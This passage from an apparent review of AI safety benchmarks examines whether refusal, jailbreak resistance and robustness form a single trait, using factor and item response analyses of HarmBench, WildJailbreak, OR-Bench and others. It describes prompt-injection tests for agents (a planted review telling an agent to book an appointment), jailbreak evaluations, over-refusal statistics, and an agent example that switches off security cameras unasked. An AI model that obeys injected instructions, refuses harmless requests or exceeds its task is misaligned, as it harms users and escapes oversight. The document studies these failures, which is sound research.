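Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that a one-dimensional item model doesn't suit every benchmark. They cite *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which tested four ways of fitting item response models in 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities weren't normally distributed. Desai and colleagues used a different fitting method, but their sample of 53 models from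 31 families is small enough to call for caution.

Finally, good tests of the same concept can still agree only weakly. Desai and colleagues point out that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting, so a safety concept may legitimately have several parts that don't correlate. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly argue that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence. A benchmark maker can reasonably defend a test on these grounds, but in doing so concedes that the test covers only part of the concept. A company that needs a model to treat job applicants fairly would then have to test for that directly, whatever the model scored on someone else's bias benchmark.

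## Factor models fitted to sets of safety benchmarks

Two research groups, in studies from August and September 2026, tried to count the traits underlying a whole set of safety tests, which can't be done by comparing benchmarks in pairs, as Desai and colleagues did. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in eight safety benchmarks, and Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, found two dimensions in a mixture of safety and reasoning benchmarks. Neither collection includes typos, harmless rewordings or injected instructions, so the results mainly concern refusal and jailbreak resistance. But if even those don't share a single factor, a general robustness factor is unlikely.

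### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 chat models, ranging from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters and including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models. Five of their benchmarks consist of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which tests whether models still refuse when the style of a request changes. OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, and Health-ORSC tests what they call contextual harm. They dropped prompts on which every model got the same result, since these can't be used to distinguish between models, and kept the other 5,067. The factor analysis used only the 134 models that had a valid score on every remaining prompt.

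They first fitted the two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight values of θ. With so few models, the discrimination estimates are unstable. If an item divides the models perfectly, for example, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. To measure this instability, they split the models into halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding a prior that shrinks extreme values raised this to 76%.

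They then correlated the eight sets of θ values and looked for factors, allowing the factors to correlate with each other.

| Number of factors | Share of variance | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

A one-factor model fit very badly. A three-factor model passed the usual threshold for CFI, but RMSEA did not reach its threshold for close fit with any number of factors. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors, and another, which uses principal components, supported two. The good CFI is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight tests have only 28 correlations and three freely estimated factors leave only seven degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

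Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB lie at one end of the strictness factor and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52, define the truthfulness factor. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which correlate at 0.58, define the contextual harm factor. Strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

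AHB and TruthfulQA correlate at −0.56, even though the factors they belong to are almost unrelated. The two tests must either have something else in common, or at least one of them also depends on the other's factor.

The names are also open to some doubt. In their post about the paper, the researchers say that they "eyeballed" the loading patterns carefully but that the names could use more validation. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects generally to exploratory models of this kind because researchers interpret the dimensions after seeing them, so the dimensions were never hypotheses that the data could reject. "Contextual harm" illustrates the problem, since the researchers themselves list AdvBench, one of the two tests that define it, as a test of refusing harmful requests, just like HarmBench.

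### Checking single prompts

The two-step procedure assumes that no prompt depends on more than one ability. To check this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted a multidimensional item response model directly to 5,055 prompts:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d).

Each language model now has several abilities, each prompt has a separate discrimination for each ability, and d is how easy the prompt is. Suppose a prompt has discriminations of 1.5 and 0.5 and d = 0. A model with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1 passes with probability σ(1), or 0.73, because the prompt gives more weight to the first ability, where the model is strong, than to the second, where it is weak.

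They tried one to four dimensions. Each time, they estimated the prompts' parameters from four-fifths of the models and used them to calculate how probable the other models' responses were. The last column below is the total log-likelihood divided by the number of responses, 677,370.

| Dimensions | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability given to each actual response |
|---|---|---|
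| One | – | 0.660 |
| Two | 14,718 | 0.674 |
| Three | 6,794 | 0.681 |
| Four | 2,286 | 0.684 |

The second dimension clearly helps, the third helps about half as much, and the fourth adds little. BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, prefers two dimensions to three. The researchers therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and the third as uncertain. (Parallel analysis of the single prompts gave 22 components, but they regard this as an upper bound because the method overcounts when there are far fewer models than items.)

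Related models could make the extra dimensions look more general than they are. Of the 192 models, 36 are Alibaba's and 19 are Mistral's, and two entries appear to have identical weights. The test held out individual models rather than whole families, so a held-out Qwen model would usually have close relatives among the models used to fit the parameters. A quirk shared only by Qwen models could therefore improve held-out prediction. Repeating the test with whole families held out would show whether the third dimension still improves prediction, and perhaps whether the second does.

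### The refusal axis and average scores

When the item-level model has only one dimension, HarmBench loads on it at 0.92, SORRY-Bench at 0.90 and OR-Bench-Hard at −0.64. So the single dimension that best summarizes these eight safety benchmarks reflects how strict a model is rather than how safe it is.

A model's position on this strictness axis depends on the developer's or deployer's instructions as well as on training. In a separate experiment, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On HarmBench, this raised θ by a median of 1.69, which is more than the typical difference between two models.

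Averaging benchmarks from opposite ends of the axis partly cancels them out. The researchers used 25 adaptively chosen prompts to estimate how held-out models rank on the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The estimated ranking correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the full benchmarks. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard's scoring, so that refusing more raised all three scores, the correlation rose to 0.96.

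The correlations among the three tests explain why. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other and at −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, the plain average has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed has one of 0.92. Using a short test adds about the same error to both averages, so the real differences between models are about half as large relative to that error in the plain average.

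The same thing happens with all eight benchmarks. With 25 randomly chosen prompts, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised recovery from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any of the more sophisticated ways of choosing prompts achieved.

However, the reversed average is a better measure of strictness, not of safety, because a model that refuses everything gets the top score. The plain average at least rewards what users want, which is refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But it is a composite in the sense of the first section, so its makers have to defend the weights. With two refusal tests and one over-refusal test, a model that refuses everything averages 0.67 and one that answers everything averages 0.33, and it's hard to see why the first should count as twice as safe.

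*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of Ai2's language models, gives nearly equal scores on one safety test to a model that refuses almost every prompt, including harmless ones, and a model that complies with most harmful prompts. The test, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts in the style of jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts in the same style, and the report averages the results of the two parts. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model, refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones, for an average of about 53. Qwen 3 32B refused 12.6% of the harmful prompts and answered all the harmless ones, for an average of about 56.

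K2-V2's results also suggest that strictness may not be a single trait. The model scored 87.9% on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts without the jailbreak styling. Even if all its errors were on safe prompts, it must have answered at least 78% of the safe prompts. So its extreme caution on WildJailbreak seems to come more from the style of the prompts than from a general reluctance to help.

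### BenchMIRT's two dimensions

Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks, without labelling the benchmarks. They have more than 34,000 questions in all. Six test reasoning, and the other ten are the safety tests from the Olmo 3 project. Two dominant dimensions emerged, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

The table shows how strongly each safety benchmark correlates with the two dimensions, with two of the reasoning benchmarks for comparison. In Ai2's published figures, higher values on the safety dimension mean less safe behaviour. Because the direction of a factor is arbitrary, the signs in that column are reversed here so that positive means safer. *Olmo 3* describes the scorers used for the safety tests.

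| Benchmark | Scorer | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer key | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Answer key | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| JailbreakTrigger | WildGuard | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| HarmBench | WildGuard | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuard | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | WildGuard | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | WildGuard | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| StrongReject | Its own classifier | −0.16 | 0.84 |
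| XSTest | WildGuard | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Its own classifier | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Answer key | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Answer key, reversed | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests correlate at 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension and much more weakly with reasoning. These correlations are the best evidence so far for a common factor in refusal under pressure. Two tests that each correlate at 0.9 with a dimension and share nothing else should correlate at about 0.8 with each other. The weak correlations with reasoning agree with Ren and colleagues' finding that jailbreak resistance doesn't simply follow capability.

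The correlations are partly circular, because each benchmark's own questions helped to define the dimension. This circularity can't explain much of the correlation for the smaller tests, though. In the Olmo 3 suite, HarmBench and Do-Anything-Now each supply only about 5% of the six tests' prompts, yet they correlate with the dimension as strongly as WildJailbreak, which supplies over a third. Do-Anything-Now also shares content with HarmBench, because it wraps jailbreak templates around harmful requests adapted from HarmBench.

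Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch and got the same two dimensions each time, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the fitting procedure. But the repeats used the same benchmarks, and Ai2 acknowledges that a different selection could produce different dimensions. BenchMIRT also has hundreds of times as many questions as models, so Jiang and colleagues' warning about item estimates applies. Its results for whole benchmarks are therefore more reliable than those for particular questions.

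BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out responses, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. But the plain benchmark average was slightly better at ranking models on held-out questions.

### Ignorance as a safety score

WMDP, which tests knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, has the strongest negative correlation in the table. The safety score in the Olmo 3 suite is the percentage of questions that a model gets wrong, so random guessing among the four options earns 75. A reply without a clearly formatted answer also counts as wrong, and therefore as safe.

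*Olmo 3*'s results suggest that models rarely earn high WMDP scores by refusing to answer, though in principle they could. K2-V2 refused or otherwise safely handled 99.7% of HarmBench's requests but scored only 35.6 on WMDP, which means it correctly answered about 64% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 safely handled only about half of HarmBench's requests but had the highest WMDP score in the report's comparisons, 55.9, because it had less of the knowledge being tested.

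Ai2 describes WMDP as negatively correlated with general reasoning and not significantly correlated with safety. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted a one-dimensional model to WMDP's biology questions alone, also counting correct answers as unsafe, and called the resulting θ a "latent safety ability". Their model recovered the order of the raw scores almost perfectly, but it would have done so equally well if θ were ignorance of biology. Ai2's analysis is more informative because telling the two apart requires other benchmarks in the same analysis, including some that measure capability.

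WMDP scores are still worth reporting because someone may remove a model's safeguards, and then its knowledge matters a great deal. But averaging WMDP with jailbreak tests lets a developer raise the "safety" score by making the model worse at biology.

### Do the factors follow the scoring methods?

In both studies, the dimensions line up suspiciously well with the way the benchmarks score responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list the scorer that they used for each benchmark, and one can set that list beside their factors:

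| Factor | Benchmark | Stated purpose | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harm | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harm | Fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | Refusing harm | LLM judge |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Avoiding over-refusal | LLM judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | BLEURT-20, which rates similarity between texts |
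| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harm | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harm | String matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching |

Language models judge all four tests on the first factor, smaller learned scorers judge both tests on the second, and string matching scores both tests on the third. This match between factors and scoring methods is an inference from the researchers' list, not one of their findings. There are 210 ways to divide eight tests into a group of four and two pairs, so a random division would match the scoring methods exactly only one time in 210. That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the decision to put BLEURT-20 and a classifier in the same category was made after seeing the factors. Pairing the two string-matching tests required no such decision, but two tests picked at random would form one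 of the two pairs about one time in 14.

The misplaced benchmarks are better evidence. The stated purpose of five tests is to measure refusal of harmful requests. The three scored by language-model judges were on the same factor, but Do-Not-Answer was grouped with a truthfulness test and AdvBench with a health test. If the factors followed content, all five should be on the same factor.

String matching could have this effect because it typically looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that replies "That could get someone killed, so let's talk about something else" has refused, but a string matcher may record that it complied. Models differ in how much they use stock phrases, and this would affect their scores on AdvBench and Health-ORSC but not on HarmBench.

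The case for a scoring effect is weaker for the truthfulness factor, because its two scorers behave differently. When the researchers collected a model's responses again, a median of 2.8% of the results changed under Do-Not-Answer's classifier and 25% changed under TruthfulQA's similarity score. This noise largely averages out over TruthfulQA's 817 questions, leaving an error of roughly one percentage point in a model's total if the changes are independent. The tests' ages could also explain why some are misplaced. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer date from 2023, a year before HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so developers have had longer to train on them.

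Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their data, so settling this wouldn't require new responses from the tested models. Someone could rescore the AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer responses with HarmBench's judge, rescore the HarmBench responses with string matching, and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench then moved to the strictness factor, the third factor was mostly an effect of how the responses were scored.

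BenchMIRT has a similar problem. WildGuard scores five of the six tests with the highest correlations with the safety dimension. It is a version of the small language model Mistral 7B trained to detect harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals (*WildGuard*, 2024). BBQ and WMDP, the two safety benchmarks with answer keys, group with the reasoning benchmarks, which also have answer keys. So the two dimensions might partly separate free-text replies scored by a classifier from answers checked by a program.

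StrongReject uses a different classifier and still correlates at 0.84 with the safety dimension, which is some reassurance. But it supplies over a third of the prompts in the six tests, so its classifier helped to define that dimension. Differences within benchmarks are more convincing. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts group with safety and its harmless ones lean towards reasoning, although WildGuard scores both. HarmBench's copyright questions also lean towards reasoning, unlike the rest of that benchmark, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* also found them distinct. Both sides of each comparison have the same judge, so the judge can't be the whole explanation.

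### Why one study has two dimensions and the other has three

The two studies had only one benchmark in common, HarmBench, and they scored it differently. The number of dimensions a study finds depends on which other benchmarks it includes. Ai2 included six reasoning tests, so one of its two dimensions was almost certain to reflect capability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included none, so all three of their factors come from safety benchmarks, and any effect of capability would be part of a factor with a different label.

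The truthfulness factor seems the most likely to reflect capability, since TruthfulQA correlated at 0.81 with capability in Ren and colleagues' data. If it largely does, and if the doubtful third factor is largely an effect of string matching, the two studies agree rather well, because each has one dimension for refusal and one for capability. This is speculative, particularly because it doesn't explain why Do-Not-Answer falls on the same factor as TruthfulQA. Adding a capability composite to the eight sets of θ values would be a simple test.

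The studies also differ in how well they could detect over-refusal. OR-Bench-Hard is one of eight benchmarks in the first study and supplies about a quarter of the prompts. In the Olmo 3 suite, the clear tests of over-refusal are the 250 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and the 250 in XSTest, which together make up under 2% of BenchMIRT's questions. Models may also differ little in over-refusal, which would leave a statistical model little variation to detect. Of the 36 models and training stages whose safety scores *Olmo 3* reports, 32 answered more than 90% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

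BenchMIRT's "safety" dimension could therefore be strictness, a tendency to refuse everything, rather than an ability to recognise harm. The two would produce almost the same correlations because there are so few harmless prompts on which models differ. Ai2's result is good evidence that its jailbreak tests share a dimension, but we can't tell from it which of the two that dimension measures.

The choice of models may also matter. All of BenchMIRT's models came out by March 2025 and have open weights. The other study included proprietary models and much newer ones, such as DeepSeek V4 and Grok 4.3. Developers' safety methods changed over that period, and the structure of the scores could have changed with them.

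### Agreement among models with similar training

A strong factor across 100 varied models may be much weaker among the models that someone is actually choosing between. *Olmo 3* compares four groups of models on the same safety suite. Ranking the final version of each model on HarmBench and on Do-Anything-Now gives these correlations:

| Group | Models | HarmBench scores | Do-Anything-Now scores | ρ |
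|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 7 | 20 to 82 | 2 to 83 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning models, 32 to 70 billion | 6 | 64 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 0.60 |
| Instruction-tuned models, 7 to 8 billion | 7 | 74 to 95 | 37 to 92 | 0.14 |
| Instruction-tuned models, 27 to 70 billion | 8 | 71 to 96 | 29 to 88 | −0.14 |

With six to eight models in each group, chance could move any of these figures by half a point or so. But the pattern is consistent with a common dimension that mainly separates models with little safety training from models with a lot. The correlation is strongest in the group where some models failed most of HarmBench, and it disappears in the two groups where every model scored above 70. Gemma 2 27B handled 91% of HarmBench's requests safely but refused only 29% of the Do-Anything-Now jailbreaks. Qwen 3 32B with its reasoning switched off handled 77% of HarmBench's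 requests safely and refused 88% of the jailbreaks, so a buyer who chose between the two by HarmBench score would get the model that refused fewer jailbreaks.

The changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model are what a single strictness dimension would produce. Scores rose on all six tests of jailbreaks and harmful requests, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

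The instruction-tuned models, by contrast, became stricter about plain harmful requests and more lenient about anything in the style of a jailbreak, which no single position on a refusal axis can represent. From the first stage of post-training to the last, the 7-billion-parameter model's HarmBench score rose from 87.7% to 94.9%, but its refusals fell from 90.0% to 75.2% on Do-Anything-Now and from 80.9% to 69.1% on harmful WildJailbreak prompts. It also answered more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The 32-billion-parameter version changed in the same directions.

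## Whether HarmBench measures one thing

HarmBench correlated at 0.89 with SORRY-Bench in one of these factor studies and at 0.90 with the safety dimension in the other. These are correlations of total scores, which can agree even if each total combines several different attributes. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues examined HarmBench item by item to see whether "harmful refusal", a model's tendency to decline dangerous or policy-violating requests, is a single attribute. Refusal is a strong candidate for a single attribute because developers deliberately train models to refuse. If it is several attributes, it would be harder to believe that robustness in general is one.

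### Why only HarmBench could be tested

The data come from HELM's safety leaderboard, which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues built from five datasets in *HELM Safety* (2024). Four of the datasets contain harmful requests, and two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the replies. Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models on these four datasets, but included only the harmful prompts from one of them, XSTest.

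They set three of the four aside as saturated. The average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench. At a pass rate of 0.93, only about six of the 81 models fail a typical item, so the correlation between two items depends on whether the same handful of models failed both. Spagliardi and colleagues did fit an item response model to Anthropic Red Team, but they assumed one dimension. Counting dimensions takes more variation than that. (The saturation is no surprise. Kaiyom and colleagues chose SimpleSafetyTests as a low bar, and they already saw signs of saturation among the top models in 2024.)

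Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed *HarmBench* to compare jailbreak attacks, but HELM leaves out the attacks and makes each harmful request directly. Robustness here therefore means refusing plain requests, which is related to resisting jailbreaks but not the same. Kaiyom and colleagues also gave nine models a version of HarmBench with jailbreak strings attached, which lowered scores by 26% on average. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.91 to 0.63 and GPT-4o mini only from 0.85 to 0.77, so GPT-4o mini overtook it. The rank correlation between the plain and jailbroken scores works out at about 0.77.

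HarmBench's text items come in three types. Standard items are self-contained harmful requests. Contextual items add a passage before the request. For example, one might profile a named voter, then ask for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes. Copyright items ask for protected text, such as song lyrics. After dropping two items, Stewart and colleagues had 199 standard, 99 contextual and 100 copyright items. They counted a reply as a pass only if both judges gave it the best possible score.

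### Testing for more than one dimension

Their simplest test is a form of parallel analysis that uses random pass-fail tables with the same shape and pass rates as the real data. Several eigenvalues exceeded the random cutoff, not just the largest.

This is weak evidence, because pass-fail items can produce extra eigenvalues above the cutoff even when there is only one dimension. Suppose refusal depended perfectly on a single ability. Two items that the same 90% of models pass would correlate at 1, but either would correlate at only 0.33 with an item that 50% pass. Easy items would then seem to share a factor that hard items lack. Simulating tables with a one-dimensional item response model would give a better cutoff. Stewart and colleagues treat the eigenvalues only as a screening result.

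Their main test was to hide a random 20% of the responses, fit various item response models to the rest, and predict the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. The exploratory models had one to ten dimensions, and any item could depend on any dimension. In the confirmatory models, each item depended on a single factor, either for its request type or for one of HarmBench's seven harm domains, such as cybercrime or harassment.

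They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the response that occurred. Lower is better. The last column below converts the log-loss back into a typical probability.

| Item response model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| Equal discrimination (Rasch) | 1 | 0.330 | 0.72 |
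| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| Exploratory two-parameter | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 0.75 |
| Rasch, by request type | 3 | 0.263 | 0.77 |
| Two-parameter, by request type | 3 | 0.258 | 0.77 |
| Two-parameter, by harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 0.77 |

The three-parameter model adds a floor to each item, a minimum probability that even the least safe model passes.

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 almost certainly exaggerates the benefit of separating the request types, because the 0.470 appears to come from a failure of estimation. The Rasch model is a two-parameter model whose discriminations are all equal, so the two-parameter model should fit the training responses at least as well. But the published AIC values (AIC is a measure of fit with a penalty for extra parameters) imply that the two-parameter model gave those responses a typical probability of only 0.63, compared with 0.73 for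 Rasch. The fair comparisons are 0.322 with 0.258, which Stewart and colleagues emphasise, or 0.330 with 0.263 for the two Rasch models. Separating the request types still clearly helps, and it did in all five splits.

The exploratory models seem to have a milder version of the same problem. Each larger model contains the smaller ones as special cases, yet the AIC values imply that the fit to the training responses doesn't improve between two dimensions and ten. All of these fits used variational inference, a fast approximate method of the kind that Jiang and colleagues found unreliable for small sets of models. So the exploratory results favour more than one dimension but don't show how many. Stewart and colleagues also decline to give a number. They prefer three request types to seven harm domains because the predictions are nearly as good with far fewer parameters.

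Better prediction with more dimensions also doesn't show that each dimension is a trait. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and found that items with similar patterns of success often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Some models lean towards one answer. That can't explain the results on HarmBench, where declining is the right response to every request, but other features of the items could have a similar effect. For instance, contextual items are longer, and a model has to connect the request to the passage to recognise the harm.

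### Room for a general factor

Stewart and colleagues rejected a single dimension, but they didn't test a model with a general factor and narrower ones beneath it. Their three factors correlate strongly enough that a general factor could well exist. The correlation is 0.785 between the standard and contextual factors, 0.603 between contextual and copyright, and 0.451 between standard and copyright.

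Suppose a general factor had loadings of 0.785 on the standard factor, 1 on the contextual factor and 0.603 on the copyright factor. It would reproduce the contextual factor's two correlations exactly and predict 0.47 for the correlation between the standard and copyright factors, close to the observed 0.451. The general factor would then be practically the same as refusal of contextual requests. If the three factors have equal variance and are weighted by their numbers of items, it would account for about 83% of the variance in the total score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, recommends a closely related figure, ω_h, for judging how close a benchmark is to one-dimensional.

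These numbers show that "more than one dimension" is compatible with a total score that mostly reflects one thing, but they don't establish that the general factor exists, because a single factor will fit almost any three positive correlations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page also reports a one-dimensional Rasch model for the same leaderboard, which predicts held-out responses well, with an AUC of 0.924.

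Most of the departure from one dimension comes from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues removed them and compared a one-dimensional model with one that had separate factors for standard and contextual items. Separate factors lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome only from about 0.75 to 0.76. The improvement appeared in all five new splits, so it probably isn't due to how the data were split. However, the one-dimensional model was the two-parameter kind that had failed on the full set, and if it was again poorly estimated, even this small gain is overstated. The researchers say the result doesn't establish two distinct attributes.

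There are good reasons to leave the copyright items out of a measure of refusal. Stewart and colleagues argue that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. In the original benchmark, Mazeika and colleagues scored these items by checking whether the reply contained the text, while for all other items an attempt was enough. They found no relation between size and robustness within model families, except that the largest models reproduced more copyrighted text, presumably because small ones couldn't. The size result fits BenchMIRT's finding that the copyright items lean towards general reasoning.

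The memorisation argument is weaker for HELM's scores, though. HELM's judges rate how harmful a reply is, so they could fail a model for inventing lyrics or pass one that quotes them accurately. The copyright factor may therefore partly reflect how the judges rate song lyrics.

### Models matched on refusal

If HarmBench scores depended only on how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests, equally strict models from different developers should be equally likely to refuse any given request. Suppose two models from different developers both refuse 80% of HarmBench's requests overall, but when asked repeatedly for a program that steals browser passwords, one refuses 95% of the time and the other 60%. Something besides overall refusal must affect that item. If the gap holds generally between equally strict models from the two developers, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF),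 meaning that test-takers of equal ability from different groups have different chances of passing it.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel method. It sorts the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability, compares the two developers within each band, and combines the results into one odds ratio for each item:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N).

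In each band, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail the item, C and D are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total. If there is only one band, and in it eight OpenAI models pass and two fail while three Anthropic models pass and three fail, then α = (8 × 3)/(2 × 3) = 4. The odds of passing are four times as high for OpenAI's models as for equally strict models from Anthropic. An α of 1 means no difference.

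With 398 items, some large ratios will occur by chance, so the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no developer differences and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of the simulated extremes. As a check, they also ran a logistic regression for each item to test whether the developer still mattered after controlling for ability. They then repeated both analyses, matching models on their refusal of requests of the same type or in the same harm domain.

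| Models matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal | 13 | 17 |
| Refusal of the same request type | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal in the same harm domain | 2 | 5 |

Finer matching can make the flags disappear. Suppose developer X's models refuse 95% of copyright requests and 75% of the others, while developer Y's refuse 65% and 85%. Both refuse 80% overall, so they count as equally strict. Every copyright item then seems to favour X. If we match the models on copyright refusals instead, the typical model from X no longer has a counterpart from Y, and no single item stands out.

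But X's models do refuse more copyright requests. Finer matching shifts this difference from the items to the ability estimates, so the lack of flagged items doesn't show that developers' models are alike. Stewart and colleagues make the same point, and say only that the pattern is consistent with a total score that combines different behaviours.

Some developer differences on individual items also seem to remain. The strict cutoff guards against even one false alarm across all the items. With a separate 5% cutoff for each item, about 20 items should be flagged by chance, but the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 94 when the researchers matched models on overall refusal and still flagged 50 when they matched them by request type. Developer differences therefore don't reduce entirely to three scores per model, although each band has only about seven OpenAI models and four Anthropic ones, so one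 unusual model can change a result.

DIF can be much more common when the groups differ more. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to translated questions with their answers in English. It flagged 48% of items on MGSM, a mathematics test, and 32% on MMLU. But a large gap in average scores doesn't by itself produce DIF. On HarmBench, closed models passed 78% of items and open models passed 51%, but no item in that comparison met the strict cutoff for DIF.

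### Related models and strict judges

The leaderboard has nearly five times as many items as models, and the models are far from independent. OpenAI and Anthropic supply 32 of the 81 models, and several entries are the same model in two settings, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues found that resistance to attacks is similar within a model family and very different between families. If Anthropic's models all respond unusually to requests for song lyrics, that alone could help produce a copyright factor. The held-out test has the same weakness as the one by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, because the models used for fitting include close relatives of the ones being predicted.

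Strict scoring may also affect the results. A reply that one judge rates as perfect and the other rates one step lower counts as a failure, the same as a reply with full instructions for making a nerve agent. This discards the difference between a slightly incautious refusal and real help, and it lets the stricter judge decide borderline cases. If the judges are stricter about some types of request than others, that could contribute to the factors. One of the judges is also an OpenAI model, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists self-preference among the known biases of LLM judges. Self-preference could account for some of the DIF between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The researchers didn't test this by rerunning the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier, and they didn't try a more lenient cutoff.

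## Agent-safety tests compared on the same models

Tests like HarmBench score what a model writes. An agent is a language model that also acts. It calls tools such as an email client or a banking service, reads the results, and decides what to do next. These results can contain instructions injected by an attacker. An agent also has to get several steps right to cause harm, so an incompetent model can look safe. For example, a weak model might agree to order a forged passport but get the email address wrong.

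If robustness is general, models that decline harmful tasks should also tend to ignore planted instructions and detect when another agent has done something dangerous. Four widely used benchmarks cover these behaviours.

### What the four benchmarks measure

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 110 harmful tasks from a malicious user, with simulated tools for carrying them out. In one task, the agent has to find a passport forger on the dark web and email an order. It earns credit for calling the right tools, calling them in the right order, writing to the right address and requesting the passport. Fixed rules check most criteria, and an LLM judge handles only narrow points such as the content of the email. A separate judge records refusals, but the main score counts only the criteria met, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses.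 Each task also has a harmless counterpart, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which helps to show what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent working for a harmless user follows instructions planted by someone else. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one "review" contains an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the booking tool. The main score leaves out invalid replies, such as those in the wrong format, because they show neither resistance nor compliance.

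*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also plants instructions, but the agent has to complete the user's task in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency or bank. It then checks the state of the environment to see whether the agent achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal or both. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. The researchers note that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they fall for the instruction.

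For *R-Judge*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2024) collected 569 records of agents at work. The model being tested labels each record safe or unsafe and takes no actions itself. Human annotators supplied the correct labels. In one record, a user leaving home tells an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too.

### A different best model on each test

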